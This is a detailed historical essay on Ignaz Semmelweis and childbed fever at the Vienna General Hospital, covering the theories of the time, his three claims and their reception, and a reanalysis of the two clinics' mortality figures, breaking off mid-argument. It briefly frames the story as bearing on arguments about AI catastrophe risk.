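# Semmelweis, childbed fever and the argument from a rejected discoverer

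## Childbed fever in Vienna and the story usually told

Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865) was a Hungarian physician who worked during the 1840s in the maternity wards of the Vienna General Hospital, then the largest maternity hospital in the world. In May 1847 he required the doctors and medical students of one of its two clinics to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women. Within weeks far fewer of the clinic's patients were dying of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth.

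In the story usually told, this was proof, and his colleagues laughed at it because they could not accept that their own hands had killed their patients. They drove him out of Vienna, he went mad and died in an asylum, and then bacteriology vindicated him. *Notes from the Editors*, published with the Classics of Medicine Library's modern reprint of his book, calls it "one of the most famous stories in the history of medicine". Medical journals still print it, and *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* (2024) calls him "a beacon of truth" amid general ignorance. The historian Irvine Loudon, in a 2013 commentary for the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of testing treatments, thought Semmelweis's deductions of 1847 original and astute, but most of what the twentieth century claimed for him "sheer nonsense". People now use the name Semmelweis to accuse others of refusing evidence.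 That accusation relies on the story being accurate, so we need to establish what happened in Vienna before it can count against people who think the case for catastrophe from advanced AI is weak.

### The disease

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection of the upper genital tract, most often with group A streptococcus, a bacterium unknown in the 1840s. Hallett (2005), in *The Attempt to Understand Puerperal Fever*, describes its course using an 1822 treatise by the Edinburgh physician William Campbell. It usually began on the third day after delivery with shivering, headache and a cold fit, then heat, sweating and thirst. Pain in the lower belly steadily worsened, the belly swelled, and the pulse could reach 140. If the pain eased, it was generally a bad sign, because it tended to mean that tissue was dying. In the typical case quoted in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*,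 a woman gives birth on Monday, is well on Tuesday, feverish by Wednesday evening and dead on Friday or Saturday.

Childbed fever killed perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the women who caught it when cases were scattered, and 70 to 80 per cent during outbreaks. Hallett gives the example of a London lying-in hospital in 1770, where 63 women gave birth, 19 fell ill and 13 of those died. Physicians could offer little besides bleeding and purging.

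### Two clinics under one roof

The Vienna maternity hospital opened in August 1784 and treated women free of charge; in exchange, they let trainees practise on them. Lucas Boër, its professor in the early nineteenth century, thought childbed fever was contagious and refused to teach obstetrics on corpses, so his students learned on a mechanical dummy. According to *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (Noakes, Borresen and colleagues, 2007), his refusal looked like resistance to the anatomical style of medicine that was making Vienna famous, and in January 1823 his former assistant Johann Klein replaced him. Klein did not believe the fever was contagious. The same year, students began routinely dissecting corpses as part of their training, including those of women who had died of childbed fever. Deaths in the hospital rose from a little over 1 per cent of deliveries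 between 1784 and 1822 to about 5 per cent over the next ten years.

According to the James Lind Library commentary, students under the new teaching began the day with post-mortems, then went straight to the maternity wards without washing their hands and performed vaginal examinations on the women there as part of their course.

By the early 1830s the hospital had too many patients for one professor to supervise, and it was split into two clinics. (Most modern accounts say 1833. Semmelweis admitted that he did not know the year.) At first both clinics trained men and women in equal numbers, and their death rates were similar. An imperial decree then assigned all male students to the First Clinic and all female students, who were training as midwives, to the Second. Semmelweis gives the date of the decree as 10 October 1840 in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever* (dated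 1861). The midwives' course did not include autopsies. From 1841 to 1846 about 10 per cent of mothers in the First Clinic died, against about 4 per cent in the Second.

The two clinics took turns admitting every woman who arrived, changing over at four in the afternoon. The First Clinic admitted for twenty-four hours from Monday and from Wednesday, and for forty-eight hours from Friday. The Second admitted for twenty-four hours from Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday. The First therefore admitted on four days a week and the Second on three, and no doctor chose which patients went where.

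Loudon points out that the hospital had in this way accidentally produced something close to a controlled trial. It was imperfect because women knew the First Clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on a day when the Second Clinic was admitting. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, suspect that healthier women succeeded more often. Noakes and colleagues doubt that many women could delay labour for a day or two.

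### Bad air, epidemics and contagion

A physician of the 1840s could attribute these deaths to miasma, epidemic influence, contagion or a combination of them.

Miasma was bad air, thought to carry particles from rotting matter that made people ill when they breathed them or lay exposed to them. Charles White of Manchester, whose 1773 treatise Hallett describes at length, blamed the sealed bedrooms in which well-off women gave birth, with a large fire, a crowd of attendants, the bed-curtains pinned together and even the keyhole stopped up. He thought the foul air turned stagnant fluids in the womb putrid. According to the theory, hospitals were worse because they put many patients and festering wounds in the same air. Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post in 1849, was still recommending ventilation late in his career, against what he described as "toxic dried vegetable organisms conveyed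 through the air" (quoted in *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*).

Epidemic influence was supposed to act on a larger scale, through "atmospheric-cosmic-telluric" conditions. These were states of the air, the heavens and the earth that settled on a whole district for a season and sickened people who were already disposed to a disease, as new mothers were thought to be to childbed fever. The disease did come in waves and was worse in winter, so the theory addressed a real pattern. Stang and colleagues calculate that deaths in the First Clinic peaked around mid-December at about twice their summer low.

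Contagion meant that the disease passed from one patient to another as the same disease, the way smallpox does. Two physicians had already argued that birth attendants could spread childbed fever. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen worked through an epidemic from December 1789 to March 1792 in which 28 of 77 patients died. According to *Bacteriological research and 'puerperal' fever*, his 1795 treatise showed that birth attendants could transfer the infection between patients. In Boston, Oliver Wendell Holmes read an essay making the same argument to a medical society in 1843. Few doctors saw it, because it appeared in a quarterly that closed within the year, though a notice of the 1855 reprint, *Puerperal Fever, as a Private Pestilence*, records that the Registrar General of England had accepted it as an authority.

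The charge that doctors killed their patients was therefore in print well before Semmelweis, and it troubled practitioners. A reviewer of the collection *Essays on the Puerperal Fever, and Other Diseases Peculiar to Women* wrote that if Gordon was right, any conscientious man who met with a case must live in fearful anxiety about the next woman he attended. Practitioners in Britain and Ireland did more to act on the idea than those on the Continent. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* describes strict precautions there, including washing hands in antiseptic liquid.

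Doctors could accept more than one of the three explanations. Holmes himself, in the text reprinted in his *Medical Essays*, granted that epidemic and local influences could also produce the disease. An outbreak at the lying-in hospital in Halle in the winter of 1840, described by the German author C. T. Litzmann, shows why the question was so hard to settle. According to an 1846 review, *The Nature, History, and Treatment of Childbed Fever*, the outbreak began in a cold season when influenza was about and ended when warm weather returned. That looks like epidemic influence, but the only three cases outside the hospital all had plain links to earlier patients.

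Most writers cared less about how the fever spread than about what it was. According to Hallett, they argued for decades over whether it was fundamentally an inflammation, which called for early and heavy bleeding, or a putrefaction. Gordon was right about transmission, but he thought the fever was an inflammation and did his patients a good deal of harm by bleeding them. Hallett suggests that the period was "pre-paradigm", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field that has no shared theory yet.

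### What Semmelweis ruled out

Semmelweis became assistant in the First Clinic on 1 July 1846. The assistant examined the women in labour before the professor's morning visit and took the students round again in the afternoon, so he saw the deaths firsthand. The main record of what he tried and thought in those months is his own book, which he wrote more than a decade later. He already had his answer by then, and hindsight may have made his progress through the wrong explanations seem more orderly than it was.

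Semmelweis's argument that the cause had to lie inside the hospital, rather than in an epidemic influence, is the best reasoning in the story. Sinclair's admiring biography, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909), gives the argument in full. The two clinics stood so close together that they shared an ante-room. For a condition of the atmosphere to kill mainly in the First Clinic, it would have had to grow stronger and weaker every twenty-four hours, for years, in step with the admission timetable. Exposure before admission could not explain the difference either, because women bound for both clinics came from the same city. Semmelweis added that when the fever was at its worst in the hospital there was hardly a case in town, whereas cholera struck both. Sinclair also relates that the usual way to stop an outbreak was to close the maternity hospital, though nobody would have proposed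 to stop cholera by closing the cholera hospital.

Three popular explanations did not fit the evidence. Many people blamed overcrowding, but the Second Clinic was always the fuller of the two, since women fled to it from the First, and in 76 months of figures the death rate did not rise and fall with the number of births. Some people thought the walls had become pestilential after so many deaths. Sinclair points out that the Second Clinic occupied the part of the hospital where fever had raged in Boër's time, before construction of the First began. Others blamed the misery and poverty of the patients, most of them unmarried, though both clinics drew on the same women.

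Arguments like this are good evidence that a factor doesn't explain the difference in death rates between the clinics. They leave open whether crowding or foul air killed some women in both, and that question came up again when Semmelweis began to make broader claims.

Semmelweis could test two of the differences between the clinics by removing them. Women in the First Clinic gave birth on their backs and women in the Second on their sides. He did not believe that the position mattered, but "like a drowning person grasping at a straw", in his words, he had the First Clinic change to the side position. The deaths continued. The other difference was the priest's route. In the Second Clinic, a priest bringing the last sacrament could reach a dying woman directly from the chapel. In the First, he had to walk through five wards to get to the sickroom, in his robes, behind an attendant ringing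 a bell, and sometimes he came more than once in a day. The sound unnerved Semmelweis too. He persuaded the priests to take a roundabout route without the bell, but according to Sinclair the difference in mortality remained.

The bell was supposed to kill by frightening the patients, and women in the First Clinic were certainly afraid. Those who found that they had entered it by mistake knelt and begged to leave. Some, hours from death, insisted that they were quite well so that no doctor would touch them. Sinclair reports two reasons Semmelweis gave for rejecting fear as the cause. As a physician, he could not see how a state of mind could produce the damage he found in the bodies. Also, women could have learned to dread the First Clinic only after it had been deadlier for some time, so fear could not explain how the excess deaths began. The second reason is much stronger, because the first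 objects only that no one could supply a mechanism, and his critics could have made the same objection to his own theory.

Semmelweis gave less thought to the charge that medical students examined women more roughly than midwives did. He answered that if a finger could fatally injure a woman, none would survive giving birth. He was right about injury, but the examinations were the right place to look for the cause.

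Several facts remained unexplained. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital almost never fell ill. Women whose labour progressed slowly almost always died in the First Clinic, but slow labour did no special harm in the Second. Newborns died with the same signs in their bodies as the mothers. The sickness also tended to strike patients one after another.

### Kolletschka's death

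In October 1846 Semmelweis lost the assistant's post to his predecessor, Franz Breit, who had won an extension. He spent the winter learning English, hoping to visit the large maternity hospital in Dublin. Breit then left for a professorship at Tübingen, and Semmelweis took a holiday in Venice instead of going to Dublin. He came back on 20 March 1847 to resume the post. Within hours he heard that Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died a week earlier.

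A student had pricked Kolletschka's finger with the knife during an autopsy. The vessels of the arm became inflamed, followed by the linings of the lungs, heart, abdomen and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same findings in hundreds of dead mothers and in their infants, and he reasoned that the disease was the same and therefore had the same cause. He knew the cause in Kolletschka's case, where the knife had carried "cadaverous particles" from the corpse into the blood. He concluded that the students had carried such particles into the women on their hands when they examined them in labour. Soap had not removed the particles, since the students' hands still smelled of the dissecting room after washing.

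Noakes and colleagues state that the corpse was a woman who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis mentions only an autopsy for legal purposes. The difference matters because a knife fouled by a childbed-fever corpse would have been just as consistent with contagion, and Semmelweis thought he had found something other than contagion.

Similar damage in two bodies does not prove a common cause, so the idea needed a test. If the particles caused the disease, destroying them chemically before each examination should reduce the deaths. Semmelweis began with liquid chlorine and later changed to chlorinated lime, which was cheaper. The death rate among women who gave birth in the First Clinic fell from 12.2 per cent in May 1847 to 2.2 per cent in June.

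The main dates from there on are these:

- **Mid-May 1847:** chlorine washing begins in the First Clinic. Semmelweis could not later recall the day.
- **20 March 1849:** his contract as assistant ends, and Carl Braun takes the post.
- **May 1850:** he lectures on childbed fever to Vienna's society of physicians.
- **15 October 1850:** he leaves for Pest, now part of Budapest, where he becomes a hospital physician and in 1855 a professor.
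- **1860:** his book appears, with 1861 on the title page.
- **13 August 1865:** he dies in a Vienna asylum, two weeks after his admission.

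## What Semmelweis claimed, and the objection to a single cause

People who call Semmelweis right or wrong often run together three claims, which he made at different times and on different evidence.

Semmelweis's procedure claim is that chlorine washing lowers deaths from childbed fever. Anyone can accept it without a view on why washing works. His local-cause claim is that matter carried on doctors' hands explains why the First Clinic had more deaths than the Second. He argued for it by elimination. Official commissions had blamed one feature of the First Clinic after another, and none of the resulting measures had brought its deaths down to the level of the Second. Washing did, and by his account nothing else in the routine had changed. His universal claim is that every case of childbed fever has the same cause, the absorption of decaying animal-organic matter.

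The universal claim goes far beyond the local-cause claim. Between 1841 and 1846, 691 women died in the Second Clinic, where the pupil midwives did no autopsies. The local-cause claim explains only why the First Clinic did worse, so a physician could accept it and still blame cold weather or epidemic influence for the 691 deaths. Semmelweis had to attribute those deaths to his one cause, along with every death in a private house far from any dissecting room. The procedure claim commits a person to even less than the local-cause claim. Carl Braun, Semmelweis's successor, believed that childbed fever had thirty causes, including matter from corpses, and so had good reason to disinfect his hands.

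Apart from the death figures, Semmelweis's best support for a local cause was that he could now explain several facts that had puzzled him. Slow labour had been deadly in the First Clinic because a woman who spent a day or more in the labour room was examined repeatedly. He reported that once the examiners washed their hands, long labours became no more dangerous there than in the Second Clinic. Women who gave birth in the street had fared better because students had not examined them during labour. He thought newborns had died because their mothers' spoiled blood reached them through the placenta before birth.

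### From corpses to living patients

In May 1847 Semmelweis suspected only corpses as the source of childbed fever, so he had everyone wash in chlorine once, on entering the labour room. Between patients they used soap and water, because he assumed nobody could pick up cadaverous particles in a room without cadavers.

In October a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus lay in the bed where rounds always began. The examiners washed with soap after touching her and went on to the others. Eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. Semmelweis concluded that ichor, the foul discharge from a wound or ulcer, could do the same harm as matter from a corpse. From then on he required washing with chlorine after any examination that might have soiled the hands with ichor.

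In November the clinic admitted a woman whose left knee was decaying and discharging. Her genitals were healthy, so Semmelweis reasoned that the examiners' hands could not have carried anything from her to the other patients. But nearly all the women in her room died. He concluded that vapour from the knee had saturated the air and entered wombs already torn by childbirth, and after that he isolated such patients.

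The October deaths contradicted the idea that corpses alone were to blame, because the women died even though the examiners' hands were free of corpse matter. Semmelweis saved the idea by widening it. This can protect a theory from any evidence, but he also drew a new rule from the wider theory, and that rule could have failed. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, regard the wider theory as a precondition for the clinic's much better results in 1848.

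His reasoning about the knee is weaker. The patient's healthy genitals meant only that the examining finger picked up nothing there. Whoever dressed the knee or changed the sheets could still have carried the discharge on their hands. In a passage that Sinclair translates, Semmelweis later counted bedclothes, sponges and the hands of midwives and nurses among the carriers. By blaming the air, he also conceded something to the believers in miasma, though only for a ward with such a patient.

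The two patients do not account for the whole setback that autumn. The First Clinic recorded 11 deaths among 278 births in October, the same number of deaths that Semmelweis attributed to the cancer patient. But 12 of 262 women had already died in September, before either patient arrived. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) leaves out the September deaths when it says that mortality stayed low for three months and rose again in October.

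Semmelweis attributed to self-infection any cases that might still occur when nobody had brought the woman anything harmful. Pieces of the placenta or of the womb's lining could stay behind after the birth and rot, and the woman then absorbed decaying matter from her own body. He thought such cases were rare and that washing could not prevent them. In the epilogue to his book he looked forward to a time when the only cases of childbed fever in maternity hospitals would be self-infections.

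Self-infection let Semmelweis attribute every case to a single cause, but it also made that claim very hard to refute. If a woman fell ill and nobody could find a dirty hand, a foul sponge or a nearby patient with a discharge, he could say that she had infected herself, so no single case could count against him. But he also held that the overwhelming majority of infections came from outside the patient, and that could be tested. If he was right, a hospital that enforced strict washing and isolated dangerous patients should have seen its deaths fall to a low level and stay there.

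### A disease defined by its cause

Semmelweis seems to have first made the universal claim, that all cases of childbed fever share one cause, in his lecture to Vienna's society of physicians on 15 May 1850. The philosopher K. Codell Carter, who also translated Semmelweis's book, gives this date in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory* (1985). Two Vienna colleagues, Ferdinand Hebra and Joseph Skoda, had announced the discovery earlier, but neither had suggested a single cause for all cases.

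Semmelweis never softened the claim. In his book he maintained that childbed fever came from absorbed decaying matter "without the exception of a single case", in Sinclair's translation. In an open letter of 1862 he called this "the only eternally true cause". English physicians agreed that decaying matter could produce the fever, but they also kept the old epidemic and endemic causes. Semmelweis wrote that the important difference between them and himself was that he assumed one cause in every case.

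Physicians of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage they found at autopsy. Many things can produce the same fever or the same inflamed tissue, so a disease defined this way usually has many possible causes. Carter concludes that, given the definitions then in use, Semmelweis's claim that every case of childbed fever had the same cause was certainly false. The name "childbed fever" covered a range of disorders with no single cause in common.

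In his book, Semmelweis made the claim of a single cause true by definition. He wrote that childbed fever was "a resorption fever dependent on the resorption of decaying animal-organic matter". If a woman developed a fever and a swollen, painful belly after giving birth, and her doctors could somehow show that no decaying matter had entered her blood, most physicians would have said she had childbed fever with a different cause, but Semmelweis would have said she had a different disease. According to Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, one early critic complained that this was a verbal trick, an "Egg of Columbus". The phrase refers to a story in which Columbus bets that he can stand an egg on its end, and wins by crushing the tip.

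The critic had a point, but a new definition can be useful if the cases it groups together turn out to have other things in common. The old definition limited childbed fever to women who had recently been pregnant, while the new one also covered the deaths of Kolletschka and the newborns, whose bodies showed the same damage. Doctors could also prevent most of the deaths that the new definition covered.

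However, Semmelweis could not use a definition to settle how many of the women other physicians diagnosed with childbed fever had really absorbed decaying matter. He needed evidence for that, and his evidence from Vienna was mainly about the extra deaths in one clinic, while his claim covered every death everywhere. Allchin's *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever* quotes a sympathetic reviewer who wrote that Semmelweis "owes us a proof" that his one condition alone was responsible. The reviewer added that nearly every obstetrician still believed many cases had some other, unknown cause. I think this was a fair request, and Semmelweis did not have the evidence to meet it.

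Most physicians who responded to Semmelweis accepted the washing but rejected his claim that childbed fever had a single cause. Carter found no document from 1850 to 1861 in which anyone in Europe accepted that claim. Those who understood it rejected it, while others ignored it and thought they agreed with Semmelweis because they approved of chlorine. After his book appeared, reviewers granted that decaying matter could cause childbed fever and that washing helped in those cases. Wilhelm Lange of Heidelberg was the only obstetrician who publicly accepted that decaying matter caused every case.

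### Braun's thirty causes

Braun set out the rival view in a textbook of 1855, which he wrote with two Vienna colleagues. Over thirty-seven pages he listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever. They included:

- conception itself
- the general fullness of the body in pregnancy
- the shock of delivery to the nervous system
- the pressure of milk
- the patient's individual constitution
- emotional upset
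- mistakes in diet
- chilling
- bad ventilation
- epidemic influences

"Cadaverous infection" was number 28.

Braun put the cause that mattered most low on his list, but he gave it nearly a third of his whole discussion. Jadraque and Carter describe how he went through the literature and his own experience with chlorine and admitted that the washings could be useful against it. He did not think that doctors should trust them blindly. He wanted a strict ban on students examining women who were pregnant or in labour on any day they had touched a corpse. On this point he was more cautious than Semmelweis, who had let students come from the dissecting room so long as they washed.

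In a second textbook, two years later, Braun doubted that contact with corpses was a prominent cause of the fever in maternity clinics. He still called it "the height of irresponsibility" to let anyone examine a patient with hands that smelled of cadavers. He accepted the procedure claim with reservations, thought the local-cause claim exaggerated and rejected the universal claim, which was a consistent position. Jadraque and Carter argue that this position allowed him to attack Semmelweis bitterly for years while, by his own account, keeping up the washing.

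Braun's approach is weak because someone with thirty causes to choose from can explain any death after it has happened. A rise in mortality can be blamed on chilling in a cold month and on diet or distress in a warm one. Semmelweis took a greater risk of being wrong, at least about the death rate in a clean hospital, and he gave doctors a much clearer idea of what to do first.

Braun was also partly arguing against a view that Semmelweis no longer held. He thought Semmelweis saw corpses as almost the only source of epidemics, but Semmelweis had for years included discharges from the living as a source. According to *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*, leading Austrian obstetricians in the mid-1870s still disputed both the single necessary cause and the list of thirty causes. Braun eventually shortened the list.

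### Whether he kept announcing the only cause

Philosophers of science have long used Semmelweis as an example of good reasoning. Carl Hempel made the case famous among them, and more recent discussions include Scholl (2012), *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*. If Semmelweis reasoned so well, the long rejection of his views is puzzling. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki (2013) argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that there is no puzzle, because Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner these philosophers suppose.

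Part of her case, which builds on earlier work by Loudon, is that Semmelweis had already insisted twice, without success, that he had found the only cause of the disease before he presented his final theory. In her account, he first traced the disease only to corpses, then added self-infection, and finally attributed it to decaying matter from any source. If this is right, his critics behaved sensibly, because they had twice heard him announce the only cause and twice seen him change it, which gave them a reason to discount his next announcement before they looked at his evidence.

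Kadar and Croft reply that Semmelweis never published any interim conclusions or an account in which the cause could come only from corpses. He already described self-infection in his first public account, the lecture of May 1850.

Others had written about his work before then, but the earliest of them did not limit the cause to corpses either. Hebra mentioned other sources in his editorial of December 1847. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had visited Semmelweis in the first weeks of the washing, did the same in April 1849. He described a midwife who had infected many women by cleaning them with one dirty sponge. Skoda spoke only of corpses in his lecture to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in October 1849, but that was Skoda's own summary, and Wieger had published a fuller one six months earlier.

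Kadar and Croft have the stronger argument on the publication record. Carter's chronology, which he worked out decades before the dispute, supports them. If nobody claimed a single cause for all cases until May 1850, Semmelweis cannot have publicly failed with that claim twice before then.

They go too far, though, when they add that his theory of the cause "never changed". By his own account, Semmelweis first thought that hands once cleaned of corpse matter could not become dangerous again inside the labour room, and he abandoned that view after eleven deaths. After a second outbreak a month later, he also changed his mind about the air. Carter also thinks that Semmelweis's conception of the disease had changed by 1850. Both outbreaks came before Hebra's editorial, which matters for Tulodziecki's argument because it means Semmelweis made these corrections before anyone had published anything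 about his work. The dates also count against the claim by Lynøe and colleagues that the announcement of late 1847 rested on a premature version of the theory that left out decaying matter from living patients.

Readers thought the theory was about corpses, and that impression lasted. Like Braun, a Dr Silberschmidt had this impression, writing in a prize-winning work that Skoda and Semmelweis considered cadaveric poison the most important cause. Semmelweis retorted that Silberschmidt had not understood him. He recognised three sources, and corpses had merely been the most active one in the First Clinic. Joseph Späth, a Vienna obstetrician, stated in 1861 that the doctrine had not changed since 1847, but in 1864 he stressed that it had changed.

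This confusion is a much weaker reason for distrust than the one Tulodziecki describes, since it came mostly from secondhand accounts. Her more general point still holds, because Semmelweis did reason badly when he generalized from the extra deaths in one clinic to every case in the world, and physicians could see that without knowing his record. Kadar and Croft themselves think most of the resistance came instead from the post hoc objection, which was aimed at the procedure claim.

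### The three claims today

Semmelweis was right that washing hands in a chlorine solution reduces childbed fever. Chlorine kills the bacteria that cause the disease. Stang and colleagues reanalyzed the Vienna data and concluded that washing markedly reduced the extra risk to women whose attendants had been doing autopsies.

The claim of a local cause was mostly right. Decaying tissue contains harmful bacteria, and the students carried them from the dissecting room to the labour room. But Semmelweis was wrong about what caused the harm. He judged the danger by the smell of decay, which doesn't reliably show whether streptococci are present.

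He may also have blamed corpses too much. The James Lind Library commentary mentions that pupil midwives, unlike the First Clinic's students, did not perform routine vaginal examinations. More examinations meant more chances to carry an infection from one living patient to another, as happened in October 1847, so some of the First Clinic's extra deaths may have been unrelated to autopsies. But deaths were already low from June to August 1847, when examiners washed with chlorine only on entering the labour room and with soap between patients. That suggests most of the harm came from outside the room, and the dissecting room is the obvious source.

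Semmelweis's universal claim, that decaying matter causes every case of childbed fever, is false as he stated it. Bacteria cause the disease, and a healthy attendant who carries streptococci in the throat can infect a woman even when no decaying matter is nearby. About thirty years after Semmelweis introduced handwashing, Louis Pasteur grew *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with the disease.

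Semmelweis was closer to the truth about what kind of explanation to look for. Like him, modern doctors define the disease by its cause. They define puerperal sepsis as an infection after childbirth with signs of inflammation throughout the body, so a woman who has the fever without an infection does not have the disease. Infection is necessary but, as Jadraque and Carter point out, not sufficient. The virulence of the strain and the susceptibility of the patient also affect who falls ill and how badly. Some of the factors Braun listed, such as the patient's constitution, can therefore affect an infected woman, but none of them can cause childbed fever without an infection.

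## What the death figures showed

Semmelweis's case for hand washing depends on the hospital's records of how many women entered each clinic and how many died. Stang and colleagues reconstructed the figures from his tables, which run from 1784 to 1858, and corrected the errors they could trace. Although nobody collected these numbers to test a treatment, they are good enough to establish that the washing saved many lives. How many it saved depends on how many women would have died without it. The figures are also weaker evidence that corpses caused the fever than Semmelweis thought.

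### What the hospital counted

The mortality rate, deaths divided by admissions, is close to a woman's risk of dying but not identical to it. The clinics discharged healthy women by the ninth day, so the death count excludes those who fell ill later at home. Semmelweis also included deaths from all causes. In the one period for which he separated the causes, September 1840 to September 1842, childbed fever accounted for 92 per cent of the deaths.

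Because the figures count all deaths, nobody could have made the washing look good by changing a diagnosis. But some other cause of death might have faded away in 1847. Stang and colleagues calculated that, for this to explain the fall, about 8 of every 100 women admitted before the washing would have had to die of something other than childbed fever. Only about 10 in 100 died at all, so this explanation is incompatible with the 92 per cent figure.

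The printed tables contain errors. Semmelweis gave the Second Clinic's death rate for 1841 to 1846 as 3.38 per cent, but his own counts, 691 deaths among 17,791 women, make it 3.9. The First Clinic's rate in those years was therefore about two and a half times the Second's, not three times, as he wrote. Frank Murphy's English translation adds other errors, such as 408 deaths among 209 women in November 1842. Stang and colleagues warn against using the translation for statistics. The supplement to their paper, *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, lists many such errors, but it wrongly gives the number of women in the washing period as 6,689, when the monthly returns add up to 6,189.

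### Before and after

From July 1840 to October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the First Clinic died, or 11.3 per cent. From June 1847 to February 1849, the full months of washing under Semmelweis, 122 of 6,189 died, or 2.0 per cent.

A woman who entered the clinic before the washing began was about 5.7 times as likely to die there as one who entered afterwards. This risk ratio is the earlier death rate divided by the later one (11.26 / 1.97).

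The risk difference is the old death rate minus the new one, 11.26% − 1.97%, or about 9.3 percentage points. About nine in every 100 women, or one in eleven, lived who would have died at the old rate. At that rate, about 697 of the 6,189 women would have died, instead of 122.

Semmelweis's yearly returns give a somewhat lower starting point of 9.9 per cent, or 1,989 deaths among 20,042 women from 1841 to 1846. The monthly returns include fewer women even though they cover a slightly longer period. Semmelweis lost the figures for December 1841, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With the yearly figures as the baseline, the risk ratio is 5.0 and the risk difference is 8.0 percentage points. The fall is very large with either baseline.

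A comparison of this kind gives the washing credit for anything else that improved in 1847. The Second Clinic offers a way to check.

### The Second Clinic as a yardstick

The Second Clinic shared the First's building and weather. According to Jadraque and Carter, the Second Clinic's staff did not wash in chlorine while Semmelweis was assistant. The rates below are recalculated from the yearly counts that Semmelweis printed.

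| Year | First Clinic, deaths / women | Rate (%) | Second Clinic, deaths / women | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 / 3,036 | 7.8 | 86 / 2,442 | 3.5 |
| 1842 | 518 / 3,287 | 15.8 | 202 / 2,659 | 7.6 |
| 1843 | 274 / 3,060 | 9.0 | 164 / 2,739 | 6.0 |
| 1844 | 260 / 3,157 | 8.2 | 68 / 2,956 | 2.3 |
| 1845 | 241 / 3,492 | 6.9 | 66 / 3,241 | 2.0 |
| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4 | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8 |
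| 1847 | 176 / 3,490 | 5.0 | 32 / 3,306 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3 | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3 |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, the excess deaths in the First Clinic were gone.

A difference-in-differences calculation measures how much the gap between the clinics' death rates changed. The gap was 9.92 − 3.88 = 6.04 points from 1841 to 1846 and 1.27 − 1.34 = −0.07 points in 1848, a change of about −6.1 points. Comparing the falls in the two rates gives the same result. The First Clinic's rate fell by 8.65 points and the Second's, without any washing, by 2.54, so the First's fell by about 6.1 points more.

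This calculation assumes that, without washing, the First Clinic's death rate would have fallen by as many percentage points as the Second's, which may overstate the effect of washing. The Second Clinic's 2.5-point fall, from 3.9 to 1.3 per cent, was a drop of about two thirds. If whatever helped its patients would also have cut the First Clinic's rate by two thirds, that rate would have fallen to 3.4 per cent without washing, and washing would account only for the further fall to 1.3 per cent.

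However, much of that background fall had happened years earlier. The Second Clinic's average for 1841 to 1846 is high because 1842 and 1843 were bad years in both clinics. From 1844 to 1846 it lost 2.4 per cent of its patients, while the First lost 9.0 per cent. If the First Clinic had then improved only in proportion to the Second, it would have lost about 5 per cent of its patients in 1848, so the washing prevented about three quarters of those deaths. Even on this sceptical reading the effect is large, though smaller than the simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

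The table also contradicts Semmelweis's statement that the First Clinic's rate was below the Second's in the last seven months of 1847. In those months 56 of 1,841 women died in the First Clinic, or 3.0 per cent, while the Second lost 1.0 per cent over the whole year. The gap closed only in 1848. By then he had extended the washing to examiners who touched patients with discharges, and he had dealt with the students whose careless washing he blamed for the rise in September. Deaths fell further as the washing became stricter, as one would expect if it worked, although he explained the September rise only after it had happened.

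### Deaths that came in clusters

Loudon argues in his James Lind Library commentary that, with more than 42,000 births in the two clinics from 1840 to 1846, chance could not explain the difference between them. He is right, but large numbers can make an estimate look more precise than it is. A textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for the First Clinic's fall of 9.3 points runs from 8.7 to 9.9. This calculation treats deaths as independent, but childbed fever spread, so one death made others more likely and bad months tended to follow one another.

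Pierre La Rochelle and Anne-Sophie Julien dealt with this in *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality observed by Ignaz Semmelweis?* (2013), also written for the James Lind Library. They took the First Clinic's monthly rates from January 1841 to February 1849 and fitted a time-series model, in which the rate in any month is the sum of four parts:

- the effect of washing, which is switched off until May 1847 and on from June
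- a share of the previous month's rate, because outbreaks carry over
- a share of the unexplained error from twelve months earlier, because the same season tends to bring the same trouble
- whatever is left over

The estimated drop in June 1847, beyond what carry-over and season would produce, was 8.87 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1 and a p-value of 0.004. If washing had made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about four times in a thousand.

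The standard error matters more than the p-value because it implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 15 points, many times wider than the textbook one. The model therefore supports a real and substantial fall, but gives only a very imprecise estimate of its size.

La Rochelle and Julien's printed equation is simplified. Taken literally, its carry-over from one month to the next would make the effect of handwashing build up to about 29 percentage points, which is more than the whole death rate. They use the 8.87 as the drop in the average level, which makes sense. The plain monthly averages fell by almost the same amount, from 10.65 per cent before handwashing to 1.98 per cent after.

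The model leaves out the Second Clinic, so it cannot separate the effect of the washing from that of any other lasting change that began at about the same time. To do that, we have to go through the rival explanations.

### The low winter before the washing

Deaths in the First Clinic had fallen before anyone began washing their hands in chlorine. From November 1846 to March 1847, 75 of 1,523 women died, or 4.9 per cent. In February the rate was 1.9 per cent, as low as the average after handwashing began. It then rose to 18.3 per cent in April and was 12.2 per cent in May. Someone who noticed the low death rates in winter and summer could reasonably have thought the high spring rates were the exception.

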